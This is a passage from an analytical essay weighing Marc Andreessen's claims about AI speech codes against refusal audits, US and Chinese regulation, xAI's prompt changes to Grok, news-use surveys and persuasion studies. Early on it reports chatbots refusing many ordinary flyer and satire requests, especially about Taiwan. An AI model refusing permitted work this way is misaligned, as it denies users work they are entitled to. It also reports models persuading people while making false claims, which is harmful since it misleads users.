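When asked to write flyers and satirical poems, the same model refused 16% of requests about permissive places and 59% of requests about restrictive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, respectively. Grok 4 Fast refused none of either, so the pattern is avoidable.

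The results for Taiwan are the strangest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for Chile, Japan, Britain and the United States together. Taiwanese law protects political speech, so it can't explain the difference. The model may have learned from its training text that Taiwan is a sensitive subject, which it is mainly because of Beijing. Or caution meant to protect users may have spread too far, since many refusals mentioned danger to protesters. Neither explanation involves progressives in San Francisco deliberately shielding foreign leaders, such as the Saudi crown prince, from criticism.

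In China the government sets the rules openly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to overthrow the state. A technical standard issued in February 2024 required companies to test their models on a bank of forbidden questions and refuse at least 95% of them. It also capped refusals at 5% for questions that a model should answer, so the censors evidently want a useful product too. Elsewhere in his 2023 essay on the a16z website, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. But he treats it as a separate problem from the speech codes of American companies, while the Board's results suggest that restrictions can cross borders without any coastal elite asking for them.

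### Washington's campaign against "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" in federal purchasing. It required agencies to buy only language models that answer truthfully and serve as "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and cited altered images of the Pope and the Founding Fathers as an example of what had gone wrong. Developers selling to the government may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The government was acting as a customer, and customers may set terms for what they buy. Still, the order calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma but names none from the right. Hall adds that the administration had not explained how to measure bias or how to avoid sliding into censorship.

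A year later the administration proposed a policy that would reach beyond the AI systems it buys. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, published a draft policy under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its AI's output to serve undisclosed ideological objectives. The draft followed a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). It could cover companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups, according to Rozen and Godoy's Reuters report, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (2026).

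In its favor, the draft targets concealment. A company could keep its model's slant if it told customers about it, which would answer Andreessen's complaint without banning any opinion. But the FTC would have to decide which answers are ideological. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The headline of Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) makes the same charge. The legal scholar Clay Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, notes that all but one of the FTC's examples of distortion are hypothetical, whereas the Oversight Board had data.

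The critics have the better argument. An investigation is expensive even for a company that wins, so AI companies would have good reason to adjust their models to suit whoever runs the FTC. Andreessen described government agencies demanding control over speech in this way, but he expected the demands to come from the left.

### An owner's hand on Grok

The clearest cases of someone steering a chatbot's politics on purpose come from xAI, in which Andreessen's firm has invested. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's hidden instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval. In May Grok began replying to unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a theme of Musk's posts. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing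 the instructions.

In July 2025 xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days the chatbot was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the instruction and apologised. That month Grok also named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that by the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of Musk's favourite causes.

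Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compared seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. It used political quizzes, which are less misleading for tracking change in one model than for placing that model on a political scale. Yet late that summer, Americans still rated Grok the most left-leaning model. Musk could change particular answers overnight, but Grok kept its underlying lean.

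These cases support Andreessen's fear that a very small group, sometimes one man in Grok's case, can write its views into a system that millions of people use. But they don't support his description of who is in that group.

### The Biden meetings and Masnick's charge

Andreessen's most serious allegation against government concerns meetings he says he had with Biden officials in 2024. As Hot Air quotes him, they said that the government was going to "completely control" AI and told him not to back AI start-ups, because these were "not going to be allowed to exist". He says that when he asked how that could work, since the mathematics was already public, they answered that they could classify it. He called the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and said that he and his partner Ben Horowitz decided afterwards that they had to endorse Trump.

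The two men had told a milder story in July 2024, when they explained that endorsement on their own podcast. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes the recording at length. The officials they said they had met included the chief of staff Jeff Zients, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan and the commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Horowitz complained that the White House thought it knew that start-ups "aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies would be able to field big models. This was a forecast, and a common one at the time, but by December the two men were describing it as a prohibition. Perhaps they had held back until the election was over, or perhaps they had come to remember the prediction as a threat.

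The officials' published policies are their best answer. At the end of July 2024, Raimondo's department recommended against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and proposed monitoring them for risks instead. Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests but did not limit how many companies could build them. An official may still have said something alarming in private, but these policies are evidence against a settled plan to abolish AI start-ups.

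Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, argued in that June 2026 article that the investors' complaint "was never about *policy*" and that they wanted access. On the podcast, they were offended that Biden would not meet them and delighted by a three-hour dinner with Trump. Trump's platform promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing", but Masnick's headline says that Trump is now "shutting down AI".

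On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a leading AI company, withdraw its two most advanced models. A 15 June headline on the news site AllSides gave the government's reason as a "security threat". The models returned on 1 July.

Masnick can't show what the investors were thinking, and they may have sincerely believed Trump's promise. The action against Anthropic also wasn't censorship in the sense Andreessen's essay uses. The government said it was concerned about security, and limiting who may use a powerful model is different from limiting what it may say about politics. But the action closely resembles what Andreessen says he feared from Biden, that officials would decide which AI products may exist. An administration with that power can also influence a company's speech rules without ordering any change to them, because the company knows what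 else the government could do to it.

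## Are the stakes higher with AI than with social media?

Andreessen thinks the AI fight will matter more than the social media fight because he expects AI to become the control layer. That prediction combines four claims: people will get much of their information from AI, an AI answer will shape their beliefs more than a social media feed does, AI will make decisions as well as write text, and a few companies will control AI.

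### How many people get information from AI

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them daily. About four in ten used them to search for information, but only 13% used them for news.

Far more people still get news from social media than from chatbots. In July 2026, 75% of American adults got news from social media at least sometimes and 19% from chatbots, according to Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026). Internationally, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% call them their main source. The institute's figure for social media and video networks was 54%, according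 to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

Chatbots have already caught up with social media as a source of health information for American adults. About 32% had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year, the same share as had used social media for it, according to KFF's *Poll* (2026).

Many people also read AI summaries in search results, without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults come across these summaries at least sometimes. In the February survey, six in ten said they read them. This is the best evidence for Andreessen's prediction, because search companies put AI between readers and the websites they are looking for, whether or not the readers asked for it.

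Readers can still check a chatbot's answer against its sources. In 27 countries, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. That is nearly half of chatbot news users, although the figures are rounded and people may exaggerate how often they check. Some users are also wary of what they read. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes.

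Chatbot use is growing fastest in countries where people already get much of their news from platforms. Among the youngest adults, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. Andreessen could easily be right about where people will get their information. But in late 2026, rules on what Facebook may show still affect more people's news than rules on what ChatGPT may say.

### Whether an answer persuades more than a feed

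A smaller audience would matter less if each AI answer had a much larger effect. Two large studies published in December 2025 tested whether chatbots can change political opinions.

For a study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and paired each with a model told to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew the model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. These effects were about four times as large as those of political advertisements in 2016 and 2020, Science in Poland reports.

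Similar experiments in Canada and Poland shifted opposition supporters by up to ten points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, their commentary on both studies, that about a third of the American effect remained a month later.

The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues in Britain, with nearly 77,000 participants. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The models were most persuasive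 when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British finding that conversation helps is more convincing because it comes from a much larger sample.

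A newer study suggests that the effects are real but mostly fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI models beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The advantage came from speed and volume. When the researchers limited a model to human-length messages at human typing speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The researchers contacted participants in the three opinion experiments again five to ten months later, in September 2026. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

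None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a social media feed. They show that a conversation with a chatbot can persuade more than a single message, an advertisement or a skilled person typing. A feed works by showing someone thousands of posts over several years, and Hackenburg and Wagner's team point out that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness when the aim is to influence a whole population.

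The researchers also instructed their models to persuade, whereas Andreessen worries about chatbots that give politically slanted answers to ordinary questions or refuse to answer them. One left-leaning answer about rent control will probably sway a reader less than a 14-minute argument designed to change his mind, although he may read many such answers.

The 2026 study nonetheless supports part of his fear. Even if both sides in a political contest rely on the same AI models, the companies that build them could tilt the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A campaigner whose Facebook post was refused could write it himself, but he would be at a disadvantage because his opponent would have a better persuader. The audience may not notice errors. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were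 false.

### A deleted post and a refused loan

Andreessen's larger claim is that AI will make decisions, but his example of a loan is far from censorship. A bank's AI system that turns down a mortgage application doesn't suppress speech the way Facebook does when it deletes a post about immigration.

When Facebook removes Anna's post, she loses the audience she had for it, but she can publish the same words elsewhere. She can read Facebook's rules, and she can usually find out which one the company thinks she broke and ask for a review. The rule may be vague and the review careless, but she knows roughly what the dispute is about.

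Ben may lose the house. He can apply to another lender, possibly at a higher interest rate, but he can't write himself a mortgage the way Anna can repost her opinion. He also can't read the rule behind his refusal. Lenders keep their scoring models secret, and a model that weighs hundreds of factors may not contain a rule that anyone could read. US law requires the bank to give him the main reasons for the refusal, such as too much debt for his income, if he asks. It doesn't generally entitle him to appeal to someone at the bank, although he can dispute errors in his credit report and apply again. In the European Union, someone refused by a fully automated system can usually demand that a person review the decision.

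Removing every speech restriction from every chatbot wouldn't help Ben, because he hasn't said anything that anyone wants to suppress. He needs to know whether the system treated him worse because of his race, sex or age, which US lending law forbids, whether it used correct facts, and whether he had a fair chance to answer them. The US Constitution requires government bodies to give people that fair chance, which lawyers call due process, so it could protect a family from a decision by a public school's AI system. Ben's protection from a private bank has to come from ordinary legislation.

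Andreessen's definition of speech codes could even hurt Ben. In the 2023 essay on the a16z website, he calls "algorithmic bias" the "mathematical counterpart" of hate speech and includes it among the concerns that he says are spreading from social media to AI. But testing for algorithmic bias is how a regulator would discover that the bank's system discriminates. Andreessen could reply that such tests are political too, since someone has to decide which differences between groups are unfair. That's true, but it's an argument about lending law, and Ben would be worse off without the tests.

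The two cases would merge if the bank refused Ben because of his opinions. Andreessen told Weiss that politically controlled AI would create a "China-style, social credit system nightmare", as UnHerd quotes him. He has identified a real gap, because the federal law against credit discrimination doesn't list political opinion as a forbidden ground. But a bank could punish people for their opinions using an ordinary spreadsheet instead of AI, and a law that closed the gap would need to cover that too.

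Chatbots and lending are also less connected than his phrase "control layer" suggests. Lenders scored applicants by computer for decades before ChatGPT, using models trained on repayment records. A left-leaning chatbot and a biased lending model can come from different companies and have different faults. They would become more connected if lenders used general-purpose language models to read applications and recommend decisions, because any slant in those models could then affect who gets a loan.

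### Whether a few companies control AI

Andreessen fears that two or three companies will control AI together with the government. Fortune (July 2023) quoted him as saying that large AI companies were lobbying for rules to protect themselves from start-ups and open-source developers. His remedy is competition, and according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, his essay calls for open-source AI to be distributed freely and opposes a government-protected cartel.

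The chatbot market in late 2026 is concentrated, but it doesn't look like that cartel. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, 44% of American adults in the February survey used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. OpenAI has a large lead, but anyone who dislikes ChatGPT's answers can quickly switch to a competitor.

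Open-weight models make it even harder for a few companies to control AI. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best of them about three months behind the best closed models. A government can order a company to withdraw a closed model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

*Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, published by Andreessen's firm a16z, says Chinese open models reached 30% of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025. The figure comes from the firm's study with OpenRouter, a service developers use to reach many models, so it doesn't represent the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT directly. The firm also invests in companies that benefit from open models.

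Competition from China is an awkward remedy for political control, because Chinese developers have to follow their government's speech rules at home. Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove some of the resulting restrictions, but few have the skill or patience.

Open weights also give more people the power to persuade. Hackenburg and Tappin's team took a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added a system that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. The model's persuasive effect rose from about six points to nine, matching or exceeding a much larger GPT-4o model. Open weights weaken the hold of a few companies, as Andreessen wants, but they would also help anyone running a covert propaganda campaign.

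Competition helps Ben much less, because the bank chooses the lending system. He can try another bank, but banks that buy the same system may all refuse him. A pupil whose school uses an AI system to mark essays has even less choice, since changing schools is far harder than changing chatbots. Ben could use an open-weight model to help him understand the refusal or draft a complaint, but the bank wouldn't have to accept the model's conclusions. Banks compete for borrowers who will repay, so they have little reason to spend money explaining their decisions to the people they reject.

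AI as a control layer is therefore most worrying where an institution chooses the system and the person affected can't leave. Andreessen's remedy works best for ordinary chatbot users, who already have several alternatives.

### "A thousand times" and "a million times"

Andreessen's multipliers are not based on any calculation, and the available measurements are far lower. A conversation with a chatbot was about one and a half times as persuasive as a written message from the same model, and about four times as persuasive as a political advertisement. About a quarter as many Americans get news from chatbots as from social media, so chatbots would need about four times as much influence on each person they reach to match social media's overall influence.

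These numbers don't cover decisions about loans, schools and medical care, which are the strongest reason to expect higher stakes with AI. Andreessen was also describing a future danger, and "by a lot" could turn out to be right if institutions hand many important decisions to AI. But the larger figures, "a thousand times" and "a million times", deserve no weight, because nobody has a common unit for comparing a deleted post with a lost house.

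### The adviser and the toaster

One objection to Andreessen's essay is that it is inconsistent. It promises that AI will augment human intelligence and improve almost everything people do with it. Gideon Lichfield, then the editor of WIRED, argued in the magazine in June 2023 that an AI adviser can't improve people's decisions if giving it values is ruled out. Advice requires some view of what counts as better. An adviser helping a family choose a mortgage, for example, has to weigh lower monthly payments against paying off the debt sooner, and facts alone won't settle which matters more.

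Andreessen's best answer is that the values should come from the user. He objects to a small group imposing its morality on everyone, and an adviser that asked the family what it wanted would avoid this. That works for many private decisions, but it fails when the user hasn't said what he wants, because the developer must choose a default. It also fails when the people involved want different things. If a bank wants to avoid losses and Ben wants a mortgage, someone has to decide how much each aim should count in the bank's system. Lichfield's objection is therefore strongest in the institutions where Andreessen expects AI to matter most.

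The other objection is that Andreessen seems to treat AI as both trivial and all-important. He dismisses the fear that AI will kill everyone by writing that it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will" and that people own and control it. Later, when he turns to censorship, he says that how AI is allowed to operate may matter more than anything ever has.

But these statements are compatible, because a tool without aims can still concentrate power in whoever controls it. A secret police force's files, for example, gave its officers power over millions of people. If AI reliably does what its owners tell it to, a dispute over who owns it and what they may do with it could be extremely important. The argument depends on that reliability, which the essay assumes without defending. If AI systems sometimes act against their owners' instructions, the question of who controls them becomes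 harder, and the answer depends partly on research into keeping them under control.

Andreessen's claim about the control layer is harder to reconcile with what his essay says about inequality. He argues there that AI companies will sell to as many customers as possible, that everyone will eventually get the technology, and that individual users will capture most of its value. He also says that AI is "like air" and will be everywhere. If that's enough to keep power from collecting in a few hands, he has little reason to fear a small group of social engineers. He could reply, correctly, that access doesn't give people control. Billions of people can use Facebook for free, and almost none of them have any say over its rules. By the same reasoning, though, wide access to AI won't protect people from whoever sets its rules.
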